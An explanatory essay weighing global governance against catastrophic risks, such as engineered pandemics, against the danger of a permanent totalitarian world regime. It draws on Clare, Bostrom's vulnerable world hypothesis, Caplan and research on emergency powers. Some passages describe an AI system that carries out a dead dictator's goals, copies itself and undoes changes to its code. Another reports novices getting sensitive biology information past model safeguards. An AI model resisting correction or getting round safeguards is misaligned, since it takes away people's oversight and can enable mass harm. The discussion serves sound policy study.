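# Global governance of catastrophic risks and the danger of a permanent totalitarian world regime

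## What is the trade-off, and where does it come from?

Global governance of catastrophic risks means using international rules and institutions to prevent disasters that could kill a large part of humanity, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. An old objection is that a body strong enough to prevent such a disaster everywhere might also be able to rule the world, and a bad ruler with that much power might never be removed.

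An international inspectorate meant to stop anyone from making a pandemic weapon would need access to every laboratory capable of the work, including those of unwilling governments, because a single laboratory could be enough to start a pandemic. It would need to know who is buying which equipment and genetic material. It would also need the power to close any forbidden project it found, and some means of forcing a great power to comply if the project belonged to one. If the United States or China could refuse inspections, the inspectorate would fail in the cases that matter most.

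Suppose the inspectorate works. It has a map of the world's biological research, a right of entry that no government can refuse, and enough force to back up that right. A faction that took over its leadership could use these powers against political opponents. The harm would depend on how far the powers extend beyond biology.

### Totalitarianism, global governance and world government

In *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare defines totalitarianism as a kind of autocracy that enforces the population's complete subservience to the state. Few people submit to this willingly, so such a state relies on mass violence, surveillance and an imposed ideology. Most autocracies are not totalitarian. A military junta, for example, may jail its critics and otherwise leave people alone.

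Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries, millennia or forever. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. Clare worries about a government of that type with no end in sight, whose subjects would have very little hope of anything better. He considers this as bad as extinction or worse.

Global governance is any arrangement that reliably settles problems between states. A treaty on one class of weapons counts if it has inspectors who can enforce it. World government is the strongest form of global governance, in which a single authority can impose its will on every state. Some scholars define global governance more narrowly. Anne-Marie Slaughter, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) surveys, uses the term for a loose kind of collective regulation without coercion, which excludes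 inspectors with the power to enforce a treaty.

The same entry gives Richard Falk's list of minimum requirements for a world government: binding third-party settlement of all disputes, general disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. The pandemic inspectorate has enforcement powers over one activity and little else on that list. States keep their armies and could use them against inspectors who abused their power. But an inspectorate able to coerce a great power could probably also resist one, so a narrow treaty becomes more like a world government as it becomes more effective against unwilling states.

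### Kant, Russell and the Baruch Plan

People debated this trade-off long before anyone could engineer a virus. Kant (1795), in *Perpetual Peace*, held that states ought in theory to leave their lawless condition by joining one growing state of nations. Since they did not want to, he settled for a "negative surrogate", an alliance that averts war but is always in danger of breaking down. He preferred even this to a single power that had overrun the rest, which would become a "soulless despotism" and finally lapse into anarchy (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Kant thus expected a world tyranny to collapse eventually, whereas Bertrand Russell expected a strong world authority to last and welcomed the prospect. In a speech to the House of Lords on the atomic bomb, printed in Hansard (1945), Russell dismissed paper bans as unenforceable and argued that whoever finally held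 the bomb must be "strong enough to fight a great Power". He recommended giving a strong international body sole use of atomic energy, which he said would be "a self-perpetuating system", but did not ask what would follow if the body fell into bad hands. Seven months later, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch 1946), which the American delegate presented to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, inspect and license the others, and hold the exclusive right to do research on atomic explosives. No veto would protect a state that broke the rules. Baruch hoped that success might open the way to controlling other weapons of mass destruction, and named biological ones among the dangers. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly,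 according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He was in effect warning of capture, in which an authority acting in everyone's name would serve one power. The charge also suited Soviet interests, since Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build his own bomb. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from adoption.

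### Why a regime might last

Kant doubted that a world despotism could hold together. Clare considers what might change that. He argues that stable totalitarianism would ruin humanity's long-term future only if a totalitarian regime emerged, dominated the world or a large part of it, and entrenched itself indefinitely.

The emergence of a totalitarian regime is the least doubtful step. Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China and the Khmer Rouge regime all existed within one lifetime. Broader figures on autocracy and democracy are weaker evidence, indirect at best, because most autocracies are not totalitarian. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies about half of the world's countries as autocracies and a fifth as closed autocracies, where citizens cannot vote for party leaders or legislators. Democracy spread widely from the nineteenth century on, but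 Clare notes that the world is slightly less democratic than it was twenty years ago.

Domination is much harder. The Mongols at their height controlled about 20% of the world's land and 30% of its people, and the British Empire about a quarter of each. Clare thinks a state well ahead of its rivals in AI might get further. It could coordinate large numbers of autonomous weapons, disable enemy systems with cyberattacks and speed up its own weapons research, and rivals who saw this coming might give in to threats without a war. A regime could also take over a government that is already powerful, either that of a great power or a future world government. Clare suspects a great power is the more likely target. Authoritarian rule is common, and a regime that entrenched itself in one very large country could oppress much of humanity without conquering anyone.

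No totalitarian regime has yet entrenched itself permanently, though North Korea's Kim dynasty, 76 years old when Clare wrote, has not fallen. He attributes the failures to some mixture of outside enemies, internal resistance and failed succession. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Rival factions and popular movements have undermined other rulers. Some regimes liberalise or collapse after a particularly oppressive leader dies or steps down, because new people bring new ideas. Clare cites the Soviet Union, which broke up a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

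In his view, advanced AI could weaken all of these forces. Outside enemies matter less to a state with a decisive military lead, especially if it can monitor everyone else's technical progress and strike anyone who starts to catch up. Inside the country, automated surveillance and better lie detection could expose conspirators before they organised anything. Autonomous weapons would remove another check, because dictators have always depended on soldiers, and officers have sometimes refused orders they thought unjust.

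Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025) extends this last point from soldiers to everybody else. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Hadshar observes that anyone attempting something on that scale must at present convince many people that it is at least acceptable, but a small group with a large AI workforce would not have to. The argument seems to have influenced her publisher, 80,000 Hours. It listed stable totalitarianism as an "emerging challenge" when it released Clare's profile, but it ranks Hadshar's broader problem, the concentration of power in a few hands through AI, among the most pressing in the world.

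Clare's case is most speculative on succession. A dictator might direct an AI system to keep pursuing the regime's goals after the dictator's death, with full control of the state's military, surveillance and cybersecurity. The system could exist in many copies, use error-correcting software to undo any change in its code, and move to new hardware. These measures would preserve the code, but they would not by themselves ensure that it kept doing what the dictator had wanted in circumstances the dictator never foresaw. Even if the system drifted from the dictator's intentions, the result could still be a tyranny.

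Clare acknowledges that new technology may also help people share information and support resistance, and he expects the rest of the world to fight hard against any attempt at permanent rule. He considers stable totalitarianism possible but far from the most likely future.

### Only one of the four scenarios starts with prevention

Clare describes four ways this might happen. In "global domination", a totalitarian government gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, for instance by building an AI system that can stop anyone from building another, and then subdues its rivals. In "collapse of democracy", an AI system centralises power inside a non-totalitarian state, or perhaps a global institution, and somebody uses it to undermine democratic checks and become a dictator. In "one country is lost", a more modest scenario, the government of one large country uses surveillance and AI to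 entrench itself at home. It can buy, copy or steal the technology instead of inventing it, and the rest of the world stays free.

The remaining scenario, which Clare calls "centralised power drifts toward totalitarianism", is the one that concerns the pandemic inspectorate. International institutions grow stronger, perhaps because governments want to coordinate better, avoid wars and reduce global risks. National governments may hand over control peacefully and democratically. Then, slowly or suddenly, the systems built to prevent misuse of dangerous technologies come to serve totalitarian actors, who use them to entrench their power. Nobody has to conquer the world for this to happen, and the people who build the institutions may have only good intentions. The other scenarios can start from ambition or rivalry, without any programme to prevent a catastrophe.

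Freedom and safety could both be at risk whether or not the world builds strong protective institutions. Refusing to build them would close off one route to permanent tyranny but leave the others open, and might even widen them. Among the remedies Clare discusses are shared institutions to monitor the development of advanced AI and keep it from rogue states and dictators. Global governance of this kind might block "global domination" while making the drift toward totalitarianism more likely.

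The drift scenario is worse than its likelihood alone suggests, because a totalitarian government that inherited a world government would have no foreign rivals. In the other scenarios, a regime must first defeat, deter or outlast its rivals to become permanent. War and pressure from other states ended several of the worst regimes of the last century, and this regime would face neither from the start, even without help from AI.

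### What Clare leaves open

A tyrant who captured today's international institutions would gain rather little, because their enforcement, as Clare notes, is slow and uneven. The same weakness makes them poor protection against a determined state with a dangerous laboratory. Reforms that strengthened enforcement would improve that protection, but they would also give more power to anyone who captured the institutions.

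Clare says that international institutions with strong enforcement powers might be needed to deal with catastrophic risks and problems of global coordination, but that they also carry serious risks, including capture by totalitarian actors. He takes this last concern from the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that alarm about global threats will push governments into widespread surveillance. Clare writes, "We aren't sure how exactly to trade these things off". He adds that humanity may have to accept some risk of overly intrusive government if such institutions turn out to be necessary, but he does not say whether they are. He reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the best-known case for preventive policing and global governance, as another illustration of the same difficulty, not as a call for a global surveillance state.

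An earlier, much shorter profile from 80,000 Hours was also hesitant, but it leaned somewhat further towards cooperation, concluding that some increases in cooperation were likely to be worth the danger. It was just as undecided on surveillance, and left open whether better protection against advanced bioweapons would justify the risk to political freedom.

Clare proposes research into how to do better, including how to design policies and institutions that intrude as little as possible and protect human rights. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), a newsletter piece on the profile, he describes the aim as finding ways for states to coordinate on global risks without centralising power in forms that dictators could easily subvert. The earlier 80,000 Hours profile proposed testing Caplan's argument and finding ways to make surveillance compatible with privacy and public oversight.

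Another task is to work out which policies need global agreement and which each state can carry out alone. This may be the most useful item on the list, because every risk that states can handle separately is one less reason to build a central power. Clare points out that action by individual states also seems more feasible than global coordination. In the case of engineered pandemics, for example, a country can benefit from stockpiling good protective equipment whatever its neighbours do, but it cannot on its own inspect a laboratory on another continent, and the stockpile may not protect it if the weapon made there is bad enough.

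## Why might preventing catastrophe require surveillance and global governance?

Nobody can say in advance whether a future laboratory will make a pathogen that stockpiled protective equipment can stop. Bostrom starts from this kind of ignorance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

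Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could hardly have kept this secret, because to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, and each explanation would have spread the idea. If the US government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have speculated about the reason, while scientists abroad made the same discovery. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, using informers, police raids and summary executions. Bostrom calls this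 the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

### The exact hypothesis

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough from its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for the present world order, which he defines by three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably detect and stop an individual or small group preparing an illegal act, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is also limited, so no mechanism reliably settles problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's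 motives vary widely. Many actors want money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of humanity is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less, and most of that loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the dangers of the present order would outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. He thinks a nuclear holocaust would be bad enough even if humanity survived. His definition of technology includes ideologies and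 institutional designs as well as machines, so a new method of political control could in principle be a black ball too.

### Four types of vulnerability

Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that people willing to destroy civilization, even at great cost to themselves, will probably use it to do so. The easier an attack is, the less damage each one has to do to devastate civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. Threats of punishment do not stop people who accept their own destruction, so states would need preventive policing to catch them before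 they attack. States would also need global governance if any government refused to police its own territory, because attackers in that one country could devastate civilization.

Type-2a vulnerabilities involve a few powerful actors, usually states, that can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped discourage a nuclear first strike because neither side could expect to destroy all of the other's. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. The side that struck first would survive fairly well and the other would not, so fear of being struck first could be enough to start a war. Better domestic policing would do little to prevent this. The remedy is global governance, through an authority that bans the weapons and inspects every state, or keeps its own arsenal to deter cheats.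 Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent machines in the same class, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

In Type-2b, the damage comes from many people who each do a little harm for ordinary reasons. The example is a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the world warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Global governance is again the main remedy, since some states would rather let others pay for cutting emissions. Intensive surveillance is unnecessary because emissions build up slowly, authorities can punish polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape. Policing would matter more if the harmful behaviour were hard to observe, or if a new technology allowed criminal organisations to grow much larger.

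Type-0 requires only a hidden danger, without malice or bad incentives. For example, a physics experiment might set off a reaction that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Policing and governance help least with this type because, by definition, even well-coordinated actors would weigh the risks and decide to go ahead. If someone noticed the danger in time, governance could help by stopping less cautious groups from going ahead.

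### Why not something milder?

Bostrom considers several general remedies before policing and governance. Ending technological development would mean stopping invention nearly everywhere, and he regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He thinks developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones is worthwhile, but it cannot solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defence indefinitely.

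Reducing the number of people who want to cause a disaster also helps less than one might expect. Suppose a new weapon becomes available to everybody, and nobody knows how many attackers, from one to a million, it would take to devastate civilization. That range spans six orders of magnitude, and Bostrom suggests treating each as about equally likely. If a million people are willing to attack, disaster follows whatever the true number is. If a campaign halves the willing to 500,000, the world escapes only if the true number is between 500,000 and a million. That interval covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so the halving cuts the risk by 0.3 divided by 6, or 5%. If the range spanned three orders of magnitude, the cut would be 0.3 divided by 3, or 10%. Bostrom gives the same two figures without showing the calculation.

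The result depends on the initial size of the residual. In the six-order case, if only a thousand people were willing, the risk would be 50%, and halving their number would lower it to 45%. If a single attacker could cause a catastrophe, the campaign would have to reach every willing person.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the size of the residual is not fixed. He argues that totalitarianism radicalises people, so surveillance that moved towards it could create more of the attackers it was supposed to catch. His main illustration comes from a novel, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, in which an astrophysicist turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father, so the effect is a plausible conjecture at best. Doubling the residual would also add little risk if halving it removes little. Surveillance would have to multiply the number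 of would-be attackers many times over to cancel a large gain in safety.

The narrower measures on Bostrom's list have gaps. Secrecy fails once others rediscover the idea. Controls on materials work for plutonium but not for common items such as glass and batteries. Deterrence does not stop the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, and caution by one laboratory or state does not restrain the others. Bostrom still recommends several such measures for biotechnology as partial protection, but he claims that only much stronger policing and governance would give civilization a *general* ability to survive whatever technologies it invents.

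### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom supposes that people whom no punishment could deter might make up more than one in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of 8 billion. To show what catching them might take, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, which classify what the wearer is doing in real time. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both AI systems and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose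 the Orwellian names on purpose, to remind readers that such a system could be misused.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everybody would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. He does not say which measure of GDP he uses, and for 2019 the claim holds only if GDP is adjusted for differences in prices between countries. Monitoring the roughly 7.7 billion people alive that year would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That is about 0.8% of price-adjusted world GDP, which was around $130 trillion, but about 1.2% of GDP at market exchange rates, which was a little under $90 trillion. The difference matters little, since he also expects savings on ordinary crime, police and prisons that might pay for the whole system.

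Wrongful arrests could be harder to bear. Bostrom writes that after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters in the world, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Even this ratio would require a very accurate system, one that wrongly picked out no more than one person in 10,000.

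Every country would have to take part. Bostrom thinks a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it governed well otherwise. Some authority would have to make it comply, though the argument does not require that authority to be democratic or even fully legitimate. Bostrom notes that a single superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would satisfy the hypothesis.

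### The case for building early

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to set up surveillance and global governance after a black ball appears. People understood the danger of nuclear war for decades, but the superpowers still managed only limited disarmament. International agreements take years to negotiate, and a government that has agreed may change its mind while others hold out. A surveillance system would also take many years to build. But a biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction, leaving the world days or hours to respond.

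Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. Technical and institutional safeguards might reduce the danger. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might lower the overall risk of totalitarianism, if it replaced a worse one that frightened governments would otherwise rush to build in a crisis. This is possible, but he offers no evidence that an early system would replace a crisis programme. Governments could just as well use the crisis to expand whatever they had already built.

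### Does Bostrom recommend it?

Bostrom says that arguing for the truth of the hypothesis is not a primary purpose of his paper. He considers the question open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He calls his reason for more surveillance and global governance *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts in their favour but may be outweighed. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He spends about a paragraph on the dangers of surveillance and global governance, and does not say whether the benefits outweigh them.

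Critics have read Bostrom less cautiously. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call his hypothesis the most dramatic sign yet that an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead to planetary surveillance and pre-emptive policing. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, accuse proponents of the most influential approach to existential risk of advocating "dangerous mitigation strategies". Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom's paper, because the measures in it grow only in proportion to the threat. A reader commenting on Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) went further, maintaining that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a biotechnological black ball could kill billions through a single malicious use.

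That last defence is too narrow. In the policy implications listed at the front of his paper, Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions that democratise mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and biology is only one of his examples. He also ends by urging anyone able to influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes there may be the only general protection. Some critics add that he put turnkey totalitarianism at the centre of a TED talk and other public appearances, where listeners could easily miss the qualifications. They may be right about the audience, though nobody seems to have measured the effect. His defenders have the better case about the text itself. The paper makes a conditional claim about what general protection would require and omits most of what anyone would need to know before deciding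 to build it, so a government could not justify a surveillance programme by citing this paper alone.

### Is the premise true?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog reply to an early version of the paper, Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. People often say they are, citing guns, bombs, germs, hacking and financial crashes, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg looked at an index of weapon lethality that rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support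 teams.

This is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which would be a sudden jump. No one could have predicted the atomic bomb from a graph of explosives up to 1938. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) gives the example of an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could make a little oxygen and a spark and set the whole surface alight. Nielsen adds that people rarely find dangerous weapons by chance. They find them by searching with a new understanding of nature, so a long safe history is less reassuring than it looks. The example shows that a vulnerable world is possible, but not how likely it is, and Nielsen also takes seriously the rough opposite,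 a "Friendly World Hypothesis".

It is also unclear how many people want a catastrophe. Most terrorists use violence to get something, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want to end civilization for its own sake are much rarer, and may be too isolated or incompetent to succeed. Still, Bostrom can point to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and to al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Computer crime offers a less extreme example of what people do with destructive power once it is easy to obtain. Some hackers have crippled city services for ransom, and others seem to act out of ideology or curiosity. Bostrom acknowledges that far fewer people would be willing to kill millions, but a single group might be enough if it released a pathogen that spreads by itself.

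In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) worries about a different danger, that the world becomes more fragile as it accumulates useful technologies that depend on one another. If a system needs 100 components and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. Real dependencies are often hidden. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Manheim proposes adding fragility to Bostrom's four types of vulnerability. This strengthens Bostrom's case for global governance, which might reduce fragility, but not his case for preventive policing, because a fragile system can fail without anyone intending harm.

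The best recent evidence on the power of small actors concerns AI and biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone on tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further on most intermediate steps, and a later pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with both no benefit and a substantial one.

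The results were very different for work done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison, the novices with AI beat experts who had worked without it. Most of these novices reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Both studies' results make sense if AI has made expert knowledge much easier to get while practical skill remains scarce.

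Both studies used models that are well over a year old, so they may understate what current ones can do for a beginner. Zhang and colleagues report that the AI company Anthropic found, in its own trials with novices, that its models gave notable help with acquiring bioweapons, and that this contributed to a stricter safety classification for Claude Opus 4. Until then, trials of this kind had been very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

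The larger trial by Hong and colleagues did not test the case that matters most for Bostrom's argument. Its participants were beginners who worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory provided for them. In Bostrom's pathogen scenario, five semi-skilled people work for a year to produce a weapon that kills billions. Nobody knows whether such a team could make such a weapon, and trying to find out by making one would risk creating the very technology Bostrom fears.

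## How could protective institutions become a permanent world regime, and how likely is it?

Governments may have to decide how much power to give a protective institution without knowing how large the danger is. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose worry about capture Clare shares, thinks they will tend to overestimate the danger. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. Caplan's argument and Bostrom's own warnings together describe four steps that could lead to a permanent regime: fear of a catastrophe justifies new powers, the powers outlast the emergency, someone captures them, and no foreign state remains to resist or to show that people can live differently.

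Caplan is replying to the writer Robert Wright, who imagined an international inspectorate that searches people's freezers for anthrax when evidence points to them. Wright asked his readers which they would rather lose, "Sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life?" Caplan calls this best-case thinking and worries about what the inspectorate might become.

### Fear as a reason for new powers

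Caplan expects a world government to grow slowly and peacefully, if it comes at all. His main example is environmental policy. Treaties that need everyone's consent deal with one problem at a time, so states might prefer a single treaty on all environmental matters and use economic pressure to make holdouts join. A "Global Environmental Protection Agency" with the power to do its job would then run much of what is now domestic policy, because environmental rules affect the whole economy. His precedent is the European Union, whose members had fought each other for centuries and moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest. Other regions might copy it, and the resulting unions might one day merge.

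Eighteen years later, little of this has happened. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own emissions target, and Britain left the European Union in 2020. Earlier, the Soviet Union blocked the Baruch Plan despite the fear of atomic war. Caplan was thinking in centuries, so two decades cannot refute him, but governments seem reluctant to give up sovereignty even when they are frightened.

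The investor Peter Thiel is more alarmed than Caplan. In interviews and lectures in 2025 and 2026, he argued that constant talk of existential risk will lead people to accept a one-world state, which he associates with the biblical Antichrist. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, and has invested in AI companies, so he has a business interest in how strictly governments regulate AI. His claim could still be true, but without the theology it is close to Caplan's first link, and the same history is evidence against it.

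Hobson and Corry see "existential security" as a way of globalising power. Foreigners can ignore a leader who invokes the national security of one country, but someone who claims to be protecting all of humanity claims authority over them too, and can treat disagreement as a threat to survival. Their objection applies even without a world government, because a superpower could use that claim to justify intervening abroad while every international institution stayed as weak as it is now.

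### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on the danger of turnkey totalitarianism, in which surveillance is built in advance and held in reserve. Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there when someone less scrupulous, or merely panicking, took office.

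The best evidence on how officials use exceptional powers comes from national emergencies. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019) combined V-Dem's measures of democracy with records of declared states of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracies were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one, after accounting for other influences such as economic development and inequality (Lührmann and Rooney, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, Good Authority). The revised version of the paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), raised the figure to 75%.

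These figures are relative. If a democracy had a 4% chance of declining in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would make it 7%, so most emergencies could still pass without lasting harm. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. An emergency may contribute to democratic decline, but a leader who already wants to weaken the courts may also declare one for that purpose.

The law can change quickly in an emergency. On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament gave Prime Minister Viktor Orbán the power to rule by decree for an indefinite period, according to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*. The brief adds that leaders often keep emergency measures after the situation has improved. Most declarations of emergency are lawful; *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 and identified 115, or about 13%, as unlawful. That is only mildly reassuring, because a parliament can make very broad powers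 lawful, as Hungary's did. Some governments also rule by decree without declaring an emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's president issued numerous orders at the government's initiative that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A study of declared emergencies could miss such cases.

All this evidence concerns single countries, and a world surveillance system might be harder to switch off than the measures in any of them. People can demand their old rights back when a pandemic or a war ends, but the danger of a black ball never ends, because someone could always invent another.

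### Capture, and what a captor would gain

Bostrom writes that a harmful ideology or a special interest group might capture a world government. He also says it would be further from ordinary people than national governments are, which could make it more prone to bureaucratic paralysis and to drifting away from the public interest. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that voters, who often know little about their national governments, would have even more trouble monitoring a global one. Caplan assumes that any world government would begin democratically and sees "at least a modest probability" that it would later become totalitarian. The change could be gradual. By his account, Nazi Germany tried to control nearly every area of life only in the last years of the war.

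Evidence from China, where police forces buy facial-recognition systems from private companies, bears on how useful the surveillance would be to whoever took over. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that when unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. They used 9,267 instances of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. To check whether a third factor, such as economic growth, drove both, they looked only at the part of the unrest that local weather could predict, and the effect grew to between 0.35 and 0.38.

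They used the weather again to test whether the systems worked. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already built up more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Police forces with more AI also later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, which fits Hadshar's point that rulers with AI need the cooperation of fewer people. Two years after their first contract from a police force or other security agency in a place with recent unrest, the companies were producing about 49% more software, and they became three times as likely to start exporting.

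Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. China was already an autocracy before it had this technology, so their results indicate what a captor could do with a surveillance system, but not how likely capture is. The study also measures street protests, which Caplan thinks were never the greatest threat to totalitarian rulers.

### Why the outside world matters

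Caplan points out that Stalin and Mao were very secure in power while millions of their subjects starved. After Stalin's death, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet Union afraid. Better surveillance would therefore add little to a regime's lifespan. The regimes softened under later leaders who did not want to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return to something like private farming, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms.

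Caplan thinks the most important reason senior officials in totalitarian systems lost faith was probably that freer countries were visibly richer and happier, which these officials were best placed to see. A regime can keep its next generation of leaders from making that comparison by cutting the country off, as North Korea has done. But totalitarian states have trouble innovating, so if they also stop borrowing foreign ideas, they fall behind until their neighbours can overthrow them at little risk.

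Officials of a totalitarian world government would have no foreign country to envy, and the government could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that might weaken the regime". A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be almost as stable. Succession would remain a problem, but Caplan suggested that a regime could solve it with brain scans to find secret sceptics, genetic selection for obedience, and drugs or treatments that keep the ruler alive. Clare's AI that carries on after the dictator's death would also solve it.

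Bostrom accepts that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because a regime in control of it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. The Cato Institute argues that ordinary people under such a government could no longer escape bad policies by moving to another country.

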